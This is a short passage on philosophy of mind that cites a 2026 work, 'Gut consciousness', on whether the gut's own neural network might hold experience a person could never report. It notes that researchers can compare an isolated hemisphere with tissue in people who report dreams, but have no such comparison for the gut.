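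*Gut consciousness* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the periphery in discussing whether the gut's own network of neurons might sustain some experience that the person could never report. Researchers can compare an isolated hemisphere with the same kind of tissue in people who wake up and describe their dreams, but they have no such comparison for a gut.
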